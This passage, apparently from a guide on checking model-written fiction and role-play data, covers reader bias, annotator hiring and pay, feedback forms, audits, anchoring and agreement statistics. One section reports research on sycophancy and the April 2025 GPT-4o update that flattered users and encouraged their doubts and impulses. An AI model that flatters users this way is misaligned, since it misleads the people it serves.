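Ordinary readers have some of the same prejudice. In *Bot or not*, a Villanova University study published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) asked 1,682 participants (1,498 in the preprint) to each rate one short story for quality and for how absorbing it was. They told half the participants that a person had written the story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the truth. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the study used six stories, three by human authors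 and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes.

Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, with a further 3% when participants believed that a person was the author. These effects are small, and with only three stories of each kind, one dull human story could account for much of the difference. The experiment is better evidence that readers will happily accept model-written fiction than that models write better than people.

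The effect of the label deserves more confidence, because the researchers attached both labels to the same stories. Researchers at the University of Michigan likewise found that people judged identical creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable if they thought AI had helped with it, according to the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026). If annotators know that every item in a batch comes from a model, all the scores fall together, which matters for a pass mark but not for a ranking. If the batch includes human-written stories for comparison, the developer should hide every item's origin.

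Readers who care about a genre are not necessarily harder to please. In 2025 the fantasy author Mark Lawrence invited readers of his blog to rate eight stories of about 350 words, some by award-winning authors and some by AI. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the readers could not reliably tell which were which and preferred the AI-written ones. This is weak evidence about novels, because the readers were self-selected and the stories were closer in length to a typical chat reply.

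### Recognising a model's habits

Experience of literature does not seem to help people recognise model-written text. In two further experiments with 905 adults, Sears and Weisberg asked participants to guess who had written each story. Participants were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, and did no better than chance overall. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

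Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired annotators to read 300 non-fiction articles, label each as human or AI-generated, and explain the decision in a paragraph. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and some had been paraphrased or altered in other ways to disguise their origin. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong about one of the 300 articles. Without special training, they beat most of the detection software the researchers tried. They relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler features of the text.

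In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people and found that participants could not reliably distinguish human from AI writing. This looks hard to reconcile with Russell and colleagues' results, but the two groups of participants were very different. Russell and colleagues selected heavy users, had them read hundreds of articles and combined five opinions, while Loth, Kappes and Pahl's participants gave about two judgements each.

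A story can be recognisably model-written and still be good, so detection cannot settle whether to keep it. But people who recognise the habits of model writing can name them, and supervised fine-tuning passes those faults on. An experienced novelist who has never used a chatbot may find a heroine named Elara charming, while someone who has read 200 model-written fantasies will know how often models use the name. A developer therefore has good reason to test editors on model output before hiring them, and to replace that test when the drafting model changes. The heavy users in this study had learned the habits of models from 2024, and later models may have different ones.

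### What makes people approve

People also approve of text for reasons that have little to do with the question they were asked, such as its length. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied models trained with rewards learned from preferences between responses and found that much of the improvement in reward came from longer output. In role-play, a bias toward length would make a character who should be curt, such as a sergeant, too talkative.

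A confident tone can also make annotators miss errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared crowd workers' error-spotting with more careful expert checks and found that the crowd workers noticed fewer factual errors when the text sounded assertive. A model playing Darcy could confidently tell a visitor that Pemberley is in Kent, when it is in Derbyshire. The tone suits Darcy, and an annotator enjoying the performance may not check the claim.

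The evidence on polish is more reassuring. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports quality ratings for ten pairs of human and AI texts. The ratings did not differ in six pairs, and people preferred the human text in one. The AI text scored higher in the other three, where the human text was informal, with obvious typing errors and unfinished sentences. The participants apparently reacted more to visible untidiness than to any general appeal of machine prose.

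Asking about each quality separately may also keep polish from influencing an annotator's other ratings. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated news articles on several qualities. They gave AI articles significantly higher scores for readability and for punctuation and sentence structure, but not for factual accuracy, where the difference of 0.10 points could have been chance. An annotator who can record that a story is well punctuated may find it easier to say elsewhere that nothing happens in it. Separate questions matter less when annotators rate only model drafts, since nearly all of those are polished.

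Flattery is harder to guard against. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's stated views. They also found that people sometimes chose a well-written response that agreed with a mistake over one that corrected it. Role-play gives a model many chances to flatter the annotator. If a model playing Elizabeth Bennet tells an annotator that she has never met anyone so perceptive, the annotator has to judge a compliment to themselves. Another annotator who reads the transcript afterwards has less reason to be swayed by it.

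In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that the automatic evaluations before release generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their responses with those of other users. According to Interconnects AI, those tests measured engagement time as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off".

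OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The expert testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, but like the users, they had not identified the problem as sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. They could not say what harm the change would do, and had only an impression to set against favourable numbers.

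A useful precaution when checking stories is to decide beforehand what experts can do if they sense a fault they can't yet name. If the form has boxes only for grammar, canon and policy, a batch will pass even when three editors write "something is wrong with these." The editors need a way to stop the batch while someone investigates. Users' approval can't replace the editors' judgment, because each user sees only a few conversations and may well enjoy them.

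### Who does the work now, and at what price

Journalists have become a common source of expert annotators. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026) includes an interview with a reporter who has worked for Meta. Fourth Estate Weekly's *Journalists Are Training AI to Replace Editorial Staff* interprets those interviews as showing that many take the work because they can't find jobs in journalism. One recent journalism graduate told Nieman Lab that she had been working nearly full-time for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, at about $35 an hour while looking for a writing job.

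Pay varies enormously. AFP found Outlier offering specialists $30 to $50 an hour, while Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours. Mercor, which recruits contractors for AI laboratories, advertised for journalists at $55 to $100 an hour, on contracts of three to four weeks. A few contractors make $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). According to the same article, Mercor's contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements and sometimes write rubrics, the lists of criteria by which people or models score responses.

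DeepSeek's 177,812 general samples averaged about 1,420 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words. If one annotator takes ten minutes to read and judge each sample, checking the whole set takes about 29,600 hours. That would cost $1.04 million at the $35 hourly rate and $2.96 million at the $100 rate, before training, management or a second opinion. A large developer could afford either, but it would need 59 people working 500 hours each, and good fiction editors are much harder to find in that number than careful readers.

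A journalist also isn't automatically an expert on fiction. Amabile's definition ties expertise to a field, so a good court reporter may know a lot about accuracy and concise prose but little about ghost stories. The quasi-expert results suggest this may not matter much for short fiction, but a developer that advertises "review by professional writers" should still specify what kind of writing those reviewers do.

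Working conditions also affect annotators' verdicts. Someone on a three-week contract has little time to learn long guidelines, and someone paid a cent for hours of work has a strong incentive to approve items without reading them. Non-disclosure agreements prevent annotators from telling outsiders whether they learned the guidelines or read the items.

### Matching the annotator to the question

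For each question on the form, a developer should hire the person whose answer would settle a disagreement. If that person is too expensive, a cheaper annotator can take over once the two have judged the same trial batch and mostly agreed. Kaufman and Baer's studies are trials of this kind using student work, but a developer should use its own drafts.

Any careful reader can check precise constraints and real-world facts, and crowd workers are the cheapest. Finding contradictions takes someone with the time and patience to read the whole text, usually a trained generalist paid by the hour. Whoever wrote the content policy makes the final decisions about it, but generalists can apply it to ordinary cases and send that person the ones it doesn't cover.

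To check canon, the developer should hire a fan who has passed the entrance test, or give a generalist a page on what the character knows at that point in the story. If the character is invented, the person who wrote the description can settle most disputes. Nobody can settle disputes about Elizabeth's temperament in that way, so the developer needs several fans to judge it and should expect them to disagree.

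Before hiring annotators, a team has to split the question "Is it good?" into two. Readers of the genre should say whether they enjoyed the story and would have finished it. Editors who know the drafting model's habits should say whether another model ought to learn to write that way. When the readers like a story and the editors object to it, the editors should decide whether to use it as SFT data, provided they can point to the fault in the text.

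## Running the check

After hiring annotators, a developer has to decide what kind of feedback to collect from them. An annotator who reads the flat version of Elizabeth Bennet's reply could reject it, give it 4 out of 10, prefer another draft, underline the dull sentence or rewrite the whole reply. The developer makes this choice before writing the instructions, because it determines how long each item takes and what the developer can train on.

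### Five ways to give a verdict

| The annotator | What the developer gets | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects the text | A filtered SFT set | One bad line sinks a good story, and approving takes less effort than reading |
| Scores it on a scale | A ranking, and examples for a reward model | Annotators use the same numbers differently |
| Chooses between two texts | A preference pair | Both texts may be bad |
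| Marks the faults | The place and kind of each fault | Annotators disagree about the kind, and something missing leaves nothing to mark |
| Corrects the text | A new SFT example and a preference pair | It is slow, and editors may impose their own taste |

Accepting or rejecting each draft is quickest and suits questions with a settled answer, such as whether Elizabeth could know about the elopement, but it wastes drafts that need only a small repair. Allowing revision as a third option avoids this waste. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, a Meta benchmark of how completely models answer factual questions about photographs. Annotators could accept, revise or discard each question that a model proposed, and revised questions went back for another round.

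Scores carry more information than a yes or no, but only if everyone uses the scale the same way. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had 18 trained writers score and edit paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. On a scale of 1 to 10, one writer's median score for the unedited drafts was 7 and another's was 2. With a pass mark of 5, the first would have accepted at least half of their drafts and the second would have rejected at least half of theirs.

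The researchers corrected for this by subtracting each writer's mean score, dividing by that writer's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) and converting the result back to the 1-to-10 range. The corrected scores can rank drafts if every writer saw a similar mix, but they can't support a pass mark. After the correction, a writer who scores every draft 2 or 3 because they are all bad has the same average as one who scores every draft 7 or 8.

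Asking annotators to choose between two drafts avoids the problem of scales but has problems of its own. In a follow-up paper, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) object that the usual form has no option for "neither", so the annotator has to prefer one draft even when both are bad. Adding a "neither" button fixes this with very little effort. Two separate drafts also differ in dozens of ways, and the choice doesn't show which difference mattered.

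Annotators agree more on where a fault is than on what kind of fault it is. When three of the 18 writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, the passages they marked overlapped by 57% on average. The overlap fell to 23% when it counted only passages where they also named the same kind of fault. For example, two of them called "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" a cliché, while the third deleted it as unnecessary exposition. Both descriptions are fair, so a developer who wants to count faults by kind should let annotators tick more than one kind for each passage.

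### Correcting the text

The same project is the best-documented case of professionals correcting model prose. Its 18 writers had studied or were studying creative writing at graduate level. They edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction, averaging 205 words, and made 8,035 edits, each labelled with one of seven kinds of fault. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%, although the prompt included an instruction to avoid them. Writers took about three hours to edit a batch of 25 paragraphs and earned $100 for it.

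To test whether editing helped, the researchers asked 12 of the writers to rank three versions of a paragraph: the original, a professional's edit, and an edit by the model that wrote the original. The versions appeared in random order without labels, and nobody judged a paragraph they had seen before. In 600 rankings, the professional edit came first 65% of the time and the original came last 60% of the time. The judges came from the same pool as the editors, so they may have preferred the professional edits because they shared the editors' taste, but the result is still decent evidence that corrected text is better to imitate than the original draft.

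The model's own edits fell in between, with an average rank of 1.99. The average was the same whether the model had to find the faults itself, as it did in half of the trials, or rewrote passages that a professional had marked. For those models, a person's rewriting helped more than a person's marking. That is a problem for a developer who hopes to save money by having editors mark faults and a model fix them, though newer models may well rewrite better.

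Each corrected paragraph can serve as an SFT example. It can also be paired with the original to make a preference pair in which the two texts differ only where the writer edited. The follow-up also used the scores the writers gave before and after editing as two more examples. Those scores are somewhat suspect because the writers were grading their own work.

Correction has limits even when the editors are good. Only 8% of the edits were insertions, which either added text without deleting any or lengthened the passage by at least 40 characters. Editors mostly reword and cut, so a paragraph can become less clumsy and still lack an idea. If nothing happens in a ghost story, the annotator should discard it rather than edit it.

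Editors can also change the wrong things. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, separated criticism from correction in a large set of general chat responses from NVIDIA. Three to five annotators commented on each response, and a different group edited it to address those comments. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they disliked. Those edits shortened the text by 122 characters on average, whereas edits that followed the comments lengthened it by 33. The researchers think this is because deleting is easier than writing. They also made every editor summarise their changes, which makes it easier to spot editors who followed their own preferences. They did not send editors the responses that most annotators had rated perfect or useless, because the perfect ones needed no work and the useless ones needed a complete rewrite.

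### Instructions

Annotators need a definition of each question, a list of what they may consult, and rules on what to do when they are unsure and whether they may repair the text. Lai and colleagues published the instructions for RoleCDE, their set of role-play dilemmas, and two of the rules would suit almost any check. Annotators must not fix or reinterpret a dilemma, and they should flag any they are uncertain about for review.

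The same instructions contain a mistake in the scale annotators used to grade, from 0 to 2, how sharply two values clashed. In the paper's main description, 2 means a significant conflict, but on the published instruction sheet, 0 means a significant conflict and 2 means none. The annotators' grades correlated positively with one another, so they evidently all read the scale the same way, but an outsider can't be sure which way. Buttons labelled "clear conflict" and "no conflict" would have prevented the confusion.

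Definitions alone rarely settle the hard cases, so good instructions include borderline examples with the verdict and the reason. For the question "could the character know this?", a sheet on Elizabeth at the Netherfield ball might include these:

- "Mr Darcy has treated Mr Wickham very badly." Accept. It is false, but Wickham has told her so and she believes him.
- "Mr Wickham tried to elope with Miss Darcy." Reject. It is true, but she learns it only months later.
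- "I am told that Mr Wickham has behaved infamously to Mr Darcy." Accept only if Miss Bingley has already spoken to her. In the novel she does so shortly after Elizabeth dances with Darcy.

The third example is the most useful because it depends on a few minutes of the evening, and two careful annotators could easily disagree about it. Annotators learn nothing new from a sheet that contains only obvious cases.

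### Training and testing annotators

GAMUT has one of the more demanding procedures that a developer has published. Annotators who reviewed questions studied worked examples and guidelines, then completed gold items, for which the team had already set the correct verdicts. Only those who scored at least 95% moved on to the actual review.

The second job, revising the lists of facts that a complete answer should contain, was harder. Candidates watched a video and had to score at least 90% on a quiz of ten two-part questions about the guidelines. After some practice, they attended two 45-minute training sessions, and the team clarified the guidelines in response to questions they raised there. They could reach the researchers by chat throughout.

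Those pass marks make sense for factual completeness, where an annotator can look up whether jollof rice contains tomatoes. They also work well for word limits, contradictions and what a character could know. But a 95% pass mark for judging whether the writing is good would mostly select annotators who share the taste of whoever wrote the answer key.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) chose gold items for a subjective task in a more defensible way. They needed to test crowd workers who were labelling themes in quotes from community discussions, and people often disagreed about the themes. They gave a trial set to 15 annotators and made test questions only from the labels on which 13 or 14 agreed. A developer could do the same with stories. The resulting items would catch people who aren't reading, but someone with very poor taste could still pass them all.

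The developer can make gold items for contradictions and canon errors by planting a fault in a clean story. The clean version of each story should also appear elsewhere in the batch, because otherwise an annotator could pass the test by rejecting everything.

### The pilot

A pilot tests the form as well as the people filling it in. Before their main project, Chakrabarty and colleagues had eight writers edit 25 paragraphs each and describe every fault in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 descriptions, including "fluff" and "hackneyed", into the seven categories used in the main project. There, the writers chose "Other" for only 10 of the 8,035 edits. That suggests the list was nearly complete, though a busy editor may also pick the nearest label to avoid typing a new one.

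The researchers had planned to have writers rank four versions of each paragraph. In another pilot, the writers struggled to separate second place from third, so the researchers cut the number to three.

A pilot sometimes shows that the developer has hired the wrong people. Chen and colleagues found that a general pool of annotators could not improve on the model's lists of facts, so they gave the work to a small in-house team. Human verification adds very little when the annotators can't do better than the draft, but the data would still be labeled as human-verified. To test for this, a developer can give the trial annotators some drafts with known faults and have an editor compare the results with the originals. If the annotators miss the faults, a low rejection rate is not evidence that the model's drafts are good.

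### Blind reading and disputed items

In the main check, at least two people should judge each item without seeing each other's verdicts, the name of the model or any automatic score. The developer should also shuffle the items so that one annotator doesn't receive all the horror items. Each extra annotator adds the cost of another full reading, but without independent judgments nobody can tell a clear case from a doubtful one.

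The next decision is what to do when annotators disagree. GAMUT had two people review each question and brought in a third to settle disputes. RoleCDE was stricter. It had four volunteers independently review all 7,957 groups of dilemmas, and a group passed only if all four approved it. The rest went to a fifth volunteer, the group leader, who received 620 groups (7.8%) from the check on whether a group was coherent and properly ordered by difficulty, and 2,528 (31.8%) from the check on whether the two values clashed strongly enough.

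One person therefore made more than 3,000 final decisions, by standards the paper doesn't give. The leader also seems to have rejected nothing. The finished set has 23,871 dilemmas, exactly three for each of the 7,957 groups that entered the check, so every disputed group must have stayed in the set in some form. The leader may have repaired the weak ones, but the paper doesn't give a count of repairs.

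Wang and colleagues handled disagreement by keeping the three annotators who agreed most closely about each response, because early inspection suggested that outliers tended to be mistaken. This is reasonable for general chat but would be a poor rule for fiction, where the outlier may be the only person who has noticed a problem. If four annotators enjoy Elizabeth's remark about the elopement and the fifth, who has read the novel, marks it as an error, dropping the fifth rating leaves the error undetected. When an annotator objects to specific words for a specific reason, the objection should go to someone who can check it, however many people voted the other way. Votes are more appropriate for matters of taste. Whether a close vote on taste should count as a failure is a separate question, and measures of agreement such as kappa and alpha are relevant to it.

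### Audits and reasons

An audit is a second check on work that annotators have finished. GAMUT's team audited 10% of completed jobs and sent faulty ones back with comments. While building a test set for reward models, Xia, Peng and colleagues (*STORYALIGN*, 2026) reviewed a random sample after every 50 groups of stories. Frequent small audits help because an annotator who has misunderstood a rule will have repeated the mistake at most 50 times and can still go back over those items.

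Audits of that kind test the annotators. A developer also needs to know what ended up in the training data, so it should draw the sample after all filtering is finished. *QUEST* (2026), which describes models trained to carry out research tasks, includes such an audit. Annotators first practised on a small shared set until they agreed more than 95% of the time on every criterion. They then inspected 100 tasks with definite answers and 100 open-ended ones, all drawn at random from the final SFT set. The last filter had removed many poor examples, so a sample taken before it would have given different results. Sample size limits what an audit can establish, because 100 items can easily miss a rare fault.

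Annotators should also record why they rejected or changed something as they do it, because a model's later guess at their reasons may be plausible but wrong. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the edits and their labels but not the writers' reasons. When the researchers later wanted explanations to train their models on, two professional writers supplied five examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the rest.

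A rejection note needs only the quoted words, the question they failed and one sentence of explanation. These notes save an adjudicator from guessing why a draft was rejected, and they help improve the next batch. For example, if a third of the rejected role-play replies fail because the character knows too much, the drafting prompt needs changing.

### What one reading costs

The general part of the SFT set in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much reading a full check involves:

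- 177,812 samples × 1,419.8 tokens ≈ 252 million tokens
- 252 million tokens × 0.75 words per token ≈ 189 million words
- 189 million words ÷ 240 words per minute ≈ 789,000 minutes, or about 13,000 hours

The conversion is rough because 0.75 is a rule of thumb for English, much of the set may be in Chinese, and people read more slowly when they are looking for faults. Only part of the set is creative writing or role-play, and DeepSeek does not say that annotators read every item. The total also leaves out the time to judge each sample, so it is less than half the earlier estimate of 29,600 hours. If two annotators read each item independently, the reading would take 26,000 hours. With four annotators, as in RoleCDE, it would take 52,000.

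At $35 an hour, a single reading costs about $460,000. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of R1's whole training at $294,000, including $10,000 to create the SFT data. DeepSeek's annotators may well earn less than $35 an hour, but human attention is still by far the most expensive part of producing this kind of data.

Correction costs much more still. If editors worked at the same speed and pay as Chakrabarty and colleagues' writers, editing all 189 million words would take about 111,000 hours and cost $3.7 million. A developer could sensibly have annotators accept or reject most items and pay editors to correct only the rejected ones that show promise.

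Xia and colleagues kept costs down by working on a much smaller scale. They spent roughly $10,000, including the annotation software, on 1,133 items with four stories each, or about $9 an item. The annotators were English students with bachelor's degrees. The researchers also gave them less to do on most items, which created other risks.

### How a check decays

Annotators usually judge the first hundred items more carefully than the last hundred. As they tire, their rejection rate tends to drift during a session even though the items are in random order, and they give a different verdict when an item they judged in the morning reappears in the afternoon. The developer can shorten sessions and vary the work, then plant a few repeated items to see whether this helps. RoleCDE's volunteers each made nearly 16,000 judgements across the two tasks, and Lai and colleagues do not report whether later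 judgements differed from earlier ones.

Skimming is easier to detect. At 240 words a minute, a 1,000-word story takes a little over four minutes to read, so a verdict after 50 seconds is worth very little. But annotators soon learn to leave the page open, which makes the timer useless. A better test is to plant faults at different points in the stories. An annotator who catches the faults in the opening paragraphs but misses those near the end is not finishing the stories. Paying by the hour removes most of the incentive to skim, and asking for a sentence about the ending makes skimming harder.

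A check can be designed to approve by default. For 394 of Xia and colleagues' items, four language models had already ranked the stories similarly, and annotators only had to confirm the combined ranking. If they couldn't decide, the combined ranking stood. This saved about 30% of the time a full human ranking would have taken, but the data don't show which rankings annotators confirmed and which they couldn't decide on. For another 230 items, where the models disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves.

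The researchers were more careful with 600 items that each included a human-written story. Annotators checked only whether the human story was the best of the four, and the researchers dropped only the 91 items marked "unsure". The other 509 all rank the human story first. Apparently no annotator judged a model's story to be clearly better, which is surprising given how often ordinary readers prefer model-written fiction. Either these human stories were unusually good, or the task gave annotators little room to prefer a model's story. An acceptance rate close to 100% is a sign that annotators are approving by default, especially if the items include some with planted faults. The remedy is to send items marked "unsure" to someone else.

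A suggested verdict can influence annotators even when they are trying hard. Schroeder and colleagues asked 410 crowd workers to apply thematic labels to quotes from discussions of subjects such as vaccination. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators on each quote chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the layout, and telling people that the labels came from AI did not prevent the increase. When the suggested labels were already highlighted on the form, all five annotators accepted 38% of them, compared with 8% in the unaided group.

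The usual safeguards would have missed this, because annotators who saw suggestions did about as well on the test questions as those who didn't, felt more confident, and agreed with one another more. GPT-4 also appeared to improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy was 0.47 when measured against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time either. An unaided label took 54 seconds on average and an assisted one took 66 to 79, although the assisted form had an extra question about the suggestions. Literary editors judging a story might resist suggestions better than crowd workers choosing labels, but that isn't a safe assumption.

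To detect anchoring, a developer needs a comparison group of annotators who never see the suggestions. A few deliberately wrong suggestions will show which annotators follow them. The simplest remedy is to hide any automatic score until the annotator submits a verdict, and then allow a change only with a written reason.

Annotators may also use a language model to do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. In a follow-up the same year, the estimate was around 30%, and it fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use a model and made copying and pasting difficult. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants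 on a research platform admitted using language models to help answer open-ended questions.

All of these tasks involved writing, but the same habit would be harder to detect in a check, because a click on "accept" gives a classifier no prose to examine. The written reasons for rejection are one place to look, since several annotators may start using the same tidy phrases. In correction work, an editing tool that records each change will show a pasted rewrite as a single change.

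A more direct test uses gold items that careful people get right but popular chat models get wrong. An annotator who does well on the other gold items and fails mainly on these is probably submitting a model's answers. Wang and colleagues banned annotators from using language models but let them look up facts online. Such a ban is easier to enforce if annotators work in a tool that blocks copying and are paid for the time it takes to read.

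## Measuring agreement and deciding what disagreement means

When two people have judged every item separately, the developer still has to work out what their disagreements mean. Suppose two annotators decide whether 100 model-written ghost stories are fit to imitate, with these results:

| | Second annotator passes | Second annotator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
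| First annotator fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 85 of 100 stories, so the developer could truthfully report 85% agreement. But both reviewers passed the large majority of the stories, so they would have agreed on most of them even if each had assigned the same number of passes and fails at random. Of the 20 stories that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only five.

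### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that two annotators reached with the agreement they would have reached by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each annotator kept the same pass rate but chose the stories at random. In the ghost-story check:

- both pass by chance: 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656
- both fail by chance: 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156
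- pₑ = 0.7656 + 0.0156 = 0.7812
- κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. In 1977, Landis and Koch proposed calling values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Many papers still use these labels, though the cut-offs are arbitrary.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of items. If about half the ghost stories had been bad, with 43 passed by both annotators, 42 failed by both and the same 15 in dispute, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. Some researchers see this dependence as a defect. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, warns that kappa understates agreement on rare categories. Its coders recorded which of six criteria people mentioned when explaining their judgements. For two criteria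 that came up rarely, the coders agreed 71% to 74% of the time, but kappa was only 0.27 to 0.34.

That warning is fair, but it doesn't vindicate the ghost-story check, where the rare category is the bad stories the developer is paying to find. The best solution is to publish the four numbers in the middle of the table so readers can calculate their own statistics.

### Scores, gaps and larger teams

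Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and a variant called Fleiss's kappa extends it to more. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still, because it also allows for missing verdicts and for scores on a scale:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from the whole set. For pass-or-fail verdicts, each disagreement counts as 1. For scores, larger gaps count for more, so a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. In the ghost-story check, Dₒ is 0.15 and Dₑ is about 0.22, which gives an alpha of 0.32.

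The intraclass correlation (ICC) is designed for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the stories. One common version ignores the fact that some annotators are harsher than others:

ICC = (MSₛ − MSₑ) / (MSₛ + (k − 1) × MSₑ)

Here k is the number of annotators. MSₛ grows as the stories' average scores spread apart, and MSₑ measures the variation that remains after allowing for each story's average and each annotator's harshness. The ghost stories have an ICC of 0.31 when a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

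That figure describes one annotator's verdicts. Another version of the ICC describes the average of all the annotators, and for the same 100 stories it is 0.48. Papers sometimes report only the version for the average, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which version each study used.

### How far people agree about creative writing

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, turned experts' advice about fiction into 14 yes-or-no questions, which they called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing after an older test of creative thinking. Ten other experts, including creative writing professors and literary agents, applied it to 48 stories, with three experts judging each story. Twelve of the stories were from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 of similar length from plot summaries of those stories.

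Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.41 over the 14 questions. The experts agreed more closely on how many questions a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. But the *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the questions, while the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%, so experts could agree quite often just by recognising that the magazine's stories were better.

The published pass rates make it possible to estimate how much of the agreement this explains. Suppose each expert passed stories from a given source at the reported rate, but chose which ones at random. The expected kappa would then be

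κ = 1 − [average of p(1 − p)] / [P(1 − P)],

where p is the pass rate for one source and P is the pass rate for all four together. On coherence, for example, the pass rates were 22%, 33%, 56% and 92%, which give a kappa of 0.28. The experts' actual kappa was 0.27.

| Question: does the story have... | Measured kappa | Kappa from the source alone |
|---|---|---|
| coherence? | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| good pacing? | 0.39 | 0.38 |
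| a balance of scene and summary? | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| sophisticated language? | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| an earned ending? | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| a balance of inner life and action? | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| convincing points of view? | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| surprising but fitting turns? | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| an original form? | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| freedom from cliché? | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| an original theme? | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| a believable world? | 0.33 | 0.32 |
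| developed characters? | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| subtext? | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The average in the last column is 0.40, almost the same as the measured 0.41, so on average the experts hardly agreed about which stories from the same source should pass. They did agree about more than the source when judging whether a theme was original. A developer whose drafts all come from one model will probably get a kappa well below 0.41.

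The same caution applies to *A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023), which also mixed human-written and model-written stories. Its experienced assessors reached 0.48 on a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

When every story comes from a model, agreement can be much lower. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) had three volunteers score 100 model-written stories from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.23 for craft, 0.21 for how well the story worked in its genre, 0.20 for structure, 0.08 for characterisation and 0.04 for originality.

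Even so, the scores were enough to answer the researchers' main question. Half of the stories came from models given all their instructions at once, and half from models given them one at a time. The first group scored 0.53 points higher for structure (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.74). Low agreement is a bigger problem for a developer who has to accept or reject one story than for researchers comparing two groups of 50, because random errors largely cancel out across a group.

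*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) reports a much wider spread. Three annotators each compared sets of stories from two versions of a model on the same 14 prompts. Kappa was 0.72 for creativity, 0.42 for diversity and −0.17 for quality. These figures are very rough, because for two annotators with a chance agreement of 50%, changing a single verdict out of 14 moves kappa by 0.14. The researchers then left out the human verdicts on quality and relied on automatic measures, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

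Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, asked five graduate students to rate 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence, from 1 to 3. The ICC ranged from 0.40 for originality to 0.56 for elaboration (the use of specific detail). These ICCs are for the average of the five students' ratings, so they can't be compared directly with the volunteers' lower alphas. One student's ratings alone would have an ICC of about 0.12 for originality and 0.20 for elaboration.

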